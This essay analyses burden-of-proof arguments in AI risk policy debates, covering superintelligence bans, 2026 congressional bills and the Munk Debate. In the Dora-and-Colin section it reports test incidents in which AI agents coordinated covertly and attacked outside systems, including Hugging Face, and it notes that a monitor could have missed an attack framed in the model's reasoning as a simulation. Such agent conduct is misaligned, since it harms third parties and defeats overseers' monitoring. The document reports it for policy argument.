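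Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate over whether to ban superintelligence, contains two moves of this kind. Tegmark, an MIT professor, opened by arguing that anyone who rejects the ban is saying companies should be free to build superintelligence without any consensus that they can control it. He is right about the law, because whatever a government does not forbid remains legal. But a person can think a ban is badly designed without believing that superintelligence would be safe, and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, mostly took that position.

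Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that the definition might outlaw a system that solved major problems in mathematics and harmed nobody. Tegmark replied that no definition was necessary, because an agency could require companies to show that a powerful system would not, for example, teach terrorists to make biological weapons. Ball pointed out that this was a license, not a ban. The difference matters because Tegmark has to say what a ban covers in order to defend it, whereas under a licensing system the company has to describe its own product and show that it meets the standards.

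### A ban with conditions for lifting it

The ban they were debating comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, published in October 2025. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

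This places the burden of proof differently before and after a ban. No general ban is in force, so the signers have to make a case for one. Tegmark argues that AI companies should have to satisfy independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, as the makers of medicines, cars and airplanes already do. Once a ban was in force, people who wanted to build superintelligence would have to get it lifted.

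The builders would find that difficult. A company might have good evidence that its system was controllable and still fail because many scientists remained unconvinced. The requirement of public support could block even a perfectly safe system, since people could refuse it to keep their jobs. The builders would be in the position of Wigmore's A, who loses as long as M stays unpersuaded, however good A's reasons are. The signers could fairly answer that a change affecting everyone needs everyone's consent as well as good reasons.

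Ball raised a harder problem. He thinks nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so the ban would prevent people from gathering the evidence that could justify lifting it. Drug companies avoid this difficulty because they may test a medicine on volunteers before it is approved for sale, and a ban could similarly allow restricted experiments. But Ball said this would give a small approved group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which he also considers dangerous.

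If the conditions could not be met, the ban would be permanent in practice. Some politicians openly propose a permanent ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose one on superintelligence. A developer could not lift that ban by meeting a burden of proof, and would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### Approval before release or liability after harm

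Ball would rather let people build and release new technology as long as they are not reckless or grossly negligent. Release is then the default, and anyone injured by a product can sue but usually has to prove the case. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". In the debate he added that regulators write better standards once people have experience with a technology, and that standards written in advance tend to be unrealistic and burdensome.

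Tegmark agrees with Ball about cars, for which governments gradually introduced seat belts, traffic lights and speed limits after people died. But he thinks some technologies are too dangerous for learning from mistakes, which is why nobody may buy a hydrogen bomb by promising to pay for any damage. Both appeal to established American practice, but Ball is thinking of cars and computers, and Tegmark of medicines and nuclear weapons.

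Ball concedes that lawsuits deal badly with rare disasters. If someone used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a court could bankrupt the company without compensating most of the victims. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that pandemic. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it would gain by releasing the model for a profit of $2 billion.

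Tegmark's main example of approval in advance is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He mistakenly describes it as an enormous American disaster. American regulators had refused to approve the drug, and most of the affected children were born in other countries, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

Ball's best reply is that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker has to show that particular parts, such as the turbine blades, meet technical standards, not that its plane will never crash. A general-purpose AI system has so many uses that it is hard to say what the equivalent standards would be. Tegmark answers that builders of nuclear reactors must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

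The reactor example shows that a company can meet a burden of this kind without proving that nothing will go wrong. But engineers know a good deal about how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable figures for losing control of a superintelligent machine. Tegmark would conclude that companies should wait until they have such figures. Ball thinks a requirement that nobody can yet meet amounts to a ban. Tegmark and Ball would probably agree that it is a ban but disagree about whether it is a good idea, since Ball thinks a catastrophe is less likely.

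Ball also expects others to take over a licensing system for their own purposes. Workers and businesses that AI threatens could demand that a company prove its model will not eliminate any jobs. Whately noticed a similar bias in established experts, who dislike discoveries that make their training useless. The risk of such demands is a good reason to limit what a company must prove, but not to exempt it from proving anything.

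A legislature can make lawsuits easier to win, and it can combine liability with approval. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a draft bill to help injured people sue AI developers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop a release.

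### The bills of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none yet law. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what happens to a new model if nobody makes a convincing case either way.

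Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The company would have the burden of persuasion, because it could not release the model if it failed to persuade the regulator.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check AI companies but sets no binding federal safety standards. It seems to let companies release AI systems by default, unless the government steps in.

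The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would divide responsibility for safety between the government and developers. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before anyone used them, and the models would have to meet government standards. The commerce secretary could still block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

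In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says the aim is for companies to be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Taken alone, that is closer to a burden of production, since a company could show its work without persuading anyone. The draft goes further by requiring models to meet standards. In the same release, Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. To use that power, the government would presumably have to show the danger.

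Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. During those months the government would have to find a reason to stop a model, and only later would companies have to show that their models met the standards.

SAFE would also let the regulator require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Anyone who treats continuing growth as the status quo thinks that only a pause needs a justification. With bounds in place, a company that wanted to increase capabilities faster would need permission.

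Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated a draft bill that puts the burden of proof on the government. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would not defer to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

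Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the earlier threshold for proceeding under doubt, a/(a + r), r was the harm of wrongly holding back. A court that ignored this harm would set r to zero, which makes the threshold 1, so it could block a model only if it were certain. No sensible judge would ignore the harm completely, because the department's case would be about the danger. Still, Calvin is right that a court should consider both the mistake of blocking a model wrongly and the mistake of wrongly leaving it available.

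Anthropic's approach has some merit, because officials who can ban a product on thin evidence may use that power against companies they dislike, and a hearing before a judge is a familiar protection. House members had already worried about this after a Commerce Department decision on export controls for advanced AI. In a letter released by Congressman Liccardo's office, they asked which "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied. But the draft would also override state laws on advanced AI, so Anthropic was itself asking to change existing law. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said this part of the draft was not precise enough and the company would revise it.

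Developers also set defaults for themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under its own rule, the company had to establish that a model was safe enough for the lighter safeguards. But it also judged whether it had done so, and could rewrite the rule later. Jacobs objects to this when she complains that the companies write their own rules.

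Other developers say that their critics have given them nothing definite to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, write that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, but that no standard argument or single text represents the critics' view. On Kauffeld's account this is a fair complaint against an accuser. Paul had to say which concert he meant before Nora could answer him. But the critics do not all have to agree on one text, because the developers can answer any critic who gives a definite argument.

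### Asking the optimists for their story

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start by supposing that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save us, whereas most discussions of AI and extinction assume that humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong. Kate Vredenburgh, commenting on their argument in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, counts it as an advantage that their method shifts the burden of proof to people who are confident of survival, because they have to say what they are relying on.

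The philosophers offer four survival stories:

- Technical limits keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us.
- People ban the dangerous kinds of AI.
- AI becomes very powerful, but its goals do not lead it to destroy us.
- AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and stop it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were one half, the probability would be 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or 1 in 16. Someone who puts the danger below 1 percent and is equally confident in every story could give each one at most about a 31 percent chance of failing. These numbers are only illustrations, but the method is useful because someone who is 99 percent sure of survival has to say which stories that confidence rests on, and others can then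 question it.

The burden of proof does not follow from the arithmetic, though. A skeptic can accept the same four numbers and reply that destruction requires four separate failures, so anyone who predicts it has to argue for all of them. The burden falls on the optimist only because the philosophers chose to start by assuming the worst. It would be fairer to ask anyone who is confident of either survival or destruction to explain why. Someone who says only that the risk is not yet clear has much less to explain.

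Vredenburgh thinks the model understates how much the optimists have to explain. The model treats each story as enough to save us, which makes sense if the danger is a single powerful system. But Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another philosopher, has described risks that accumulate as many AI systems spread through the economy, the military and politics. Banks weakened the financial system in a similar way before 2008 by gradually cutting their reserves, with no single bank in control. If AI can do this, technical limits on the most powerful systems might not save us.

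She also doubts that the precautionary principle will settle the matter, since it does not specify whether to judge each release separately or all of them together. Suppose the principle rules out any policy with more than a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and each new model independently carries a 0.1 percent risk. Each release passes on its own, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 releases is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, so the series fails.

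The wording of a proposition can affect both who bears the burden of proof and how hard it is to meet. If the proposition is "This model may be released", the company bears the burden, but may meet it easily because one more model rarely adds much risk. If it is "Development should be paused", the critic bears the burden, but she can count the risks of the whole series of models. A limit on the growth of capabilities, like the one in the SAFE draft, at least makes the regulator consider more than a single release.

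### Building the skeptics' case

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics of the talk about extinction from AI had argued mostly in newspapers, interviews and blogs, and hardly ever in academic papers. They set out three of the critics' arguments as premises and conclusions so that others could test them. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, so the people setting out the skeptics' arguments were not all skeptics themselves.

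In the version they call the Distraction Argument, talk about extinction draws attention from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and invading people's privacy. It supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy, and turning public debate and legislation toward the future. The researchers accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

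Anyone who uses the Distraction Argument makes a causal claim and needs evidence for it. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the risk of extinction is small, because a real danger can also distract people from other problems. The argument can be used against a proposal about where to direct attention, but not against the claim that AI poses an existential threat.

The shortage of academic papers by skeptics also matters less than it might seem, because a skeptic who merely doubts an argument has no duty to publish a theory in reply. But a skeptic who wants policymakers to act on the view that the risk is negligible does have to defend that view.

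### Stating priors instead

Some people in the online disputes would stop talking about burdens of proof. They say that people can argue forever about who has to prove what, and would learn more by stating their priors, the probabilities they give claims before considering the evidence in question. They also warn against counting a lack of proof as an argument against a claim. In their view, a bad argument for the danger of AI should leave our estimate of the danger unchanged.

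Suppose Ian begins with a 1 percent probability that a new model is dangerous, because he compares AI with earlier inventions. Joan begins with 20 percent, because she compares it with the arrival of a more capable species. They agree that a worrying test result is four times as likely if the model is dangerous. By Bayes's rule, the result raises Ian's probability to about 4 percent and Joan's to 50 percent. They can now see that they disagree about which comparison to start from, not about how to interpret the test, which is more useful than each telling the other to prove their case first.

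But the word "prior" can also hide a presumption. People in these disputes say they have a prior that governments should not force anyone to do anything, or that we should not pause a new technology. These are rules about what to do unless someone gives a good reason to do otherwise, not probabilities, so Ian and Joan could argue about them just as they would about burdens of proof.

Even with proper probabilities, Ian and Joan may have to act before they agree. If a regulator must refuse any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, Ian would approve this one and Joan would refuse it, so somebody has to decide whose estimate counts. More testing might bring their estimates closer, but only the company has the model before release, so somebody also has to decide whether the company must run the tests or let others run them.

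## One AI risk exchange judged by each account

Ian and Joan were at least willing to compare their estimates, but the two people in the invented exchange below do not compare theirs. Dora runs an AI company, and Colin thinks its work is dangerous.

1. Dora announces that her company will soon train a model more capable than any it has released.
2. Colin says that the company must not train the model until somebody has shown that it is safe.
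3. Dora tells him to prove that it is dangerous.
4. Colin tells her to prove that it is safe, since she is the one who wants to build it.
5. Dora says that her company has trained a more capable model every year and that none has caused a disaster.
6. Colin says that in 2026 AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems.
7. Dora says that this happened in a badly configured test and is unlikely in ordinary use.

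Move 6 refers to real events. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

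### Who has the presumption?

Whately would first need to know what counts as the status quo. If it is the growth of capabilities or the present law, Colin has to argue first, and the training goes ahead if he fails. If it is the set of models now in use, Dora has to argue first, and her company waits if she fails.

Even then, Dora could appeal to Whately's presumption against restrictions, because Colin wants to forbid something. He could answer that her training also restricts other people, because companies that have never dealt with her may have to defend themselves against her agents. Dora and Colin would then be in the same position as the householder and the neighbor who disagreed about the bonfire.

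If Dora has the presumption, she was unwise to offer her company's record at move 5. Whately warned against volunteering weak evidence, and Walton notes that Whately quoted the French proverb "Qui s'excuse, s'accuse" (whoever makes excuses accuses himself). A record without disasters is easy to attack, and Colin attacks it immediately.

The incident does not shift Whately's presumption, but it gives Colin an actual harm to point to, which is part of what a reformer has to show. He also has to show that waiting would make things better, which could be difficult if Dora's rivals would train similar models anyway.

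Rescher would put the initiating burden on whoever opened with a thesis. Dora spoke first, but she announced a plan, so the first disputed thesis is probably Colin's demand at move 2. After that, the presumption favors the more plausible claim. At move 5 that is Dora's claim, because it is reasonable to expect the next model to behave much like the earlier ones. Move 6 makes her claim less plausible and gives her the burden of reply.

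Colin's sources are good. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw over a thousand transcripts. Anthropic was reporting its own models' misconduct, which it had little reason to exaggerate. Like Dora at move 7, Anthropic also says such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, but that claim deserves less weight because it favors the company's own products.

Besides citing the incident, Colin has to suppose that Dora's model will resemble the ones that misbehaved and that her company could make a similar mistake in its tests. By Rescher's weakest-link rule, Dora could weaken the whole argument a good deal by showing that her test systems have no internet connection. In a tie, Colin would lose because he had the initiating burden.

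Ullmann-Margalit's rules for proceeding under doubt require Dora and Colin to agree on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose both rate the harm of waiting needlessly at 1, but Dora rates the harm of training a dangerous model at 4 and Colin rates it at 99. By the earlier formula, Dora would wait only if the chance of danger were above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. Colin would wait if it were above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent.

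Suppose also that both initially put the chance of danger at 0.5 percent, so on their own figures both would let the training go ahead. They agree that an incident like the one in July is ten times as likely if models of this kind are dangerous than if they are not. After the incident, the odds of danger rise from 1:199 to 10:199, a probability of about 4.8 percent. Colin now thinks the company must wait and Dora still does not, although they agree about all the evidence.

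The incidents happened during tests, some of them on unreleased models, so a company that considers only what its customers might do with a model will miss part of the risk. This gives Colin some reason to object before a model is released, but it is weaker support for his objection to training, because most of the danger came from what the models could reach during the tests.

### Who has taken on a burden?

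Kauffeld would look at what Dora and Colin did by speaking. Dora announced what her company would do and did not ask Colin to consider a proposal. Colin's demand is more like an accusation, because he implies she is about to put people in danger. He gives her nothing definite to answer until move 6, and even then he describes what other companies' agents did.

Under Warnock's test, Dora may still owe the public some reasons. If her company has promised to explain its safety precautions before training each new model, people can fairly count on it to do so, and it would break that promise by saying nothing. The incident also makes harm easier to foresee, which helps to meet the test's other condition.

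Kauffeld's account sets no default position. If Colin cannot support his charge, he should withdraw it. Dora's company will then train the model because nobody is stopping it, even though she has not shown that it should.

Pragma-dialecticians would say that Dora and Colin have a mixed difference of opinion. Colin holds that the company must not train the model yet, and Dora holds that it may, so each has a standpoint to defend. Colin cannot avoid his burden of proof by saying that he only doubts the model is safe, because he has also claimed that training must wait.

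Dora issues the first challenge at move 3, and Colin returns it at move 4. In van Eemeren and Houtlosser's seven-turn scheme, Dora cannot send it back, and she starts defending her view at move 5.

Whether Dora had to defend her plan first depends on whether she could expect Colin to accept it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser draw on a paper by Sally Jackson, who held that a speaker may presume a remark is acceptable to the listener unless the listener has independent reasons to doubt it, the listener doubts that the speaker is cooperating, or the context shows that the speaker expects trouble. Dora knows that many people object to her company's work. If she expected Colin to object, she had no presumption to rely on and had to defend her plan first. If she had made the same announcement to employees who were used to a new model every year, an employee who objected would have had to give reasons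 first.

The incident gives Colin an independent reason for doubt and some material for his defense, but both sides already had a burden of proof. If both defenses fail, the theory gives the company no default.

Walton's answer depends on what kind of dialogue this is. If Dora and Colin are each trying to persuade the other, both have a global burden throughout, and move 6 gives Dora a local burden to respond. If they are deliberating about what the company should do, Colin first needs a little evidence of harm, and he has none until move 6. After that, Dora has to show that the training is safe.

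Colin could also appeal to a presumption of safety, like the presumption that a gun is loaded until someone has checked it. Walton adds that people should look for objective evidence whenever they can get it without unreasonable effort or expense. Checking a gun takes seconds, but Dora cannot test a model that her company has not yet trained. The nearest equivalent is probably to test earlier models and the precautions around them.

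Colin also cannot treat waiting as obviously safe. Walton points out that doing nothing can be a significant act, because it may preserve or disrupt the current situation. If the model would have helped doctors find a treatment, waiting harms the patients who go without it.

| Account | What we need to know | Who argues first | Default | What the incident changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whately | What the status quo is, and whether a ban counts as a restriction | Whoever wants the change, unless another presumption outweighs the one against change | The status quo | It helps Colin meet a burden but does not move the presumption |
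| Rescher | Who opened with a thesis, and how reliable the sources are | Probably Colin | The more plausible claim; in a tie, whoever opened loses | Dora now has to reply |
| Error-cost rules | How bad each mistake would be, and roughly how likely danger is | Whoever wants to depart from what the rule selects | The less costly mistake to risk | It can cross one person's threshold and not the other's |
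| Kauffeld | What each has done in speaking | Colin, if he is accusing Dora | None | Colin has something definite to point to, and harm is easier to foresee |
| Pragma-dialectics | Who has a standpoint, and what they both accepted | Dora, if she expected opposition; otherwise Colin | None | It supports Colin's case, but both still have a burden |
| Walton | The type of dialogue, the theses and any special presumption | In a deliberation, Colin | None, unless they accept a presumption of safety | Dora has to answer |

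Suppose Dora and Colin argue equally badly and the company still has to decide. Whately's rule could give it an answer once Dora and Colin agree on the status quo, and the error-cost rules could once they agree on the costs, but these are among the things they are most likely to dispute. Rescher's tie rule also requires them to agree on who opened the dispute.

Kauffeld, the pragma-dialecticians and Walton could make progress without such an agreement. All of them would have Colin support his demand, and the pragma-dialecticians and Walton would also have Dora defend her plan. This would improve the exchange, because at moves 3 and 4 neither Colin nor Dora offers a reason about the model itself. But if both arguments fail, these accounts do not settle whether the company should start training, except where Walton's presumption of safety applies.

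### The best reply on each side

Dora can make a better case than she does at move 7. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four it reported. Those four occurred with the usual safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In a simulation of one task, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the worst incident, was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Dora could argue that the causes are known, that developers can fix them, and that newer models already behave better.

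The 481 million transcripts are less reassuring than they sound, because Anthropic's first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a model that cannot reach outside systems cannot attack them. A 30 percent rate of severely harmful behavior is still high, although it comes from a simulation that the models described as a simulation.

Colin's best reply is that developers did not anticipate the problem. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that view despite considerable evidence against it. One type of monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's stated reasoning made the attack look like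 part of a simulation.

With this reply, Colin has to show only that Dora's assurance is worth little, not that her next model will attack anyone. The incidents support the first claim much better than the second. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls that attack a major warning shot and says that it might be the last one we get. Colin would need to defend that prediction separately if he used it.

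Dora can still answer Colin's demand, as he worded it, with Ball's objection to the ban, that nobody can show a system is safe before building it. Colin would do better to ask her to show that the company's test systems are isolated and that its monitors catch known kinds of attack. She could meet that demand, and both would know what counted as meeting it. But if she met it, he would have to accept that the training could go ahead without proof that the finished model was safe.

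### The Munk Debate

Unlike Dora and Colin, the four AI researchers at the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, had an audience to decide who argued better. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

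Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said the debate might change their minds. Electronic voting failed at the end, so the organizers emailed ballots to ticket holders. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first gave the closing vote as 61 to 39, but a reader's comment gives the organizers' later count as 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a 3-point swing and a win for the side opposing the motion.

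The Great Debate rule gives the same winner, because LeCun and Mitchell gained 3 points while Bengio and Tegmark lost 3. But if the side with more support at the end had won, Bengio and Tegmark would have won easily, since almost two thirds of voters still agreed with them.

A swing of 3 points is a net change, so more than 3 percent of the audience could have changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) treated the swing as a count of people when it announced that only 3 percent had done so. If 13 percent had moved from yes to no and 10 percent from no to yes, the swing would also have been 3 points, although 23 percent had changed their minds.

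It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. As von Wendt points out, we do not know how many people returned the emailed ballots. Suppose an audience of 1,000 has 670 people for the motion and 330 against, and everyone keeps the same opinion. If 60 percent of the supporters and 68 percent of the opponents return their ballots, the result is still 64 to 36. A better survey would match each person's answers before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this for 89 people at a Harvard event.

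Even a reliable swing would show at most that LeCun and Mitchell had met a burden of proof in Walton's sense. They could have gained votes by raising doubts about the motion, giving good reasons to think it false, or being more likable. Bengio and Tegmark could also have made an adequate case and still lost a few votes because some supporters had come with stronger views than the evidence justified.

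The debaters disagreed about who had to prove what. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording, Mitchell said there was no scientific evidence for an existential threat, and Tegmark asked the other side for extraordinary evidence that AI was not such a threat. The motion's supporters granted that nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but they said there was clear evidence that AI systems were becoming more intelligent. The teapot is a version of Bertrand Russell's example of a claim that cannot be disproved. Growing intelligence is a fair reason to take the danger from AI more seriously than the teapot, though it does not show that more intelligent systems will threaten humanity.

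Tegmark also compared AI with new medicines. The comparison supports a rule about releasing AI systems, but the motion was about whether a threat exists. A drug company has to prove that its pill is safe even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous, and a regulator can keep the pill off the market without finding that it would kill anyone.

How much Bengio and Tegmark had to prove depends on how one reads the motion. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." On that reading, his opponents came close to conceding the motion. In von Wendt's account, LeCun said AI was about as likely to wipe us out as an asteroid, and Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, which is not zero. But von Wendt reports that Tegmark thought the AI risk was above 10 percent, and showing that would take far more evidence.
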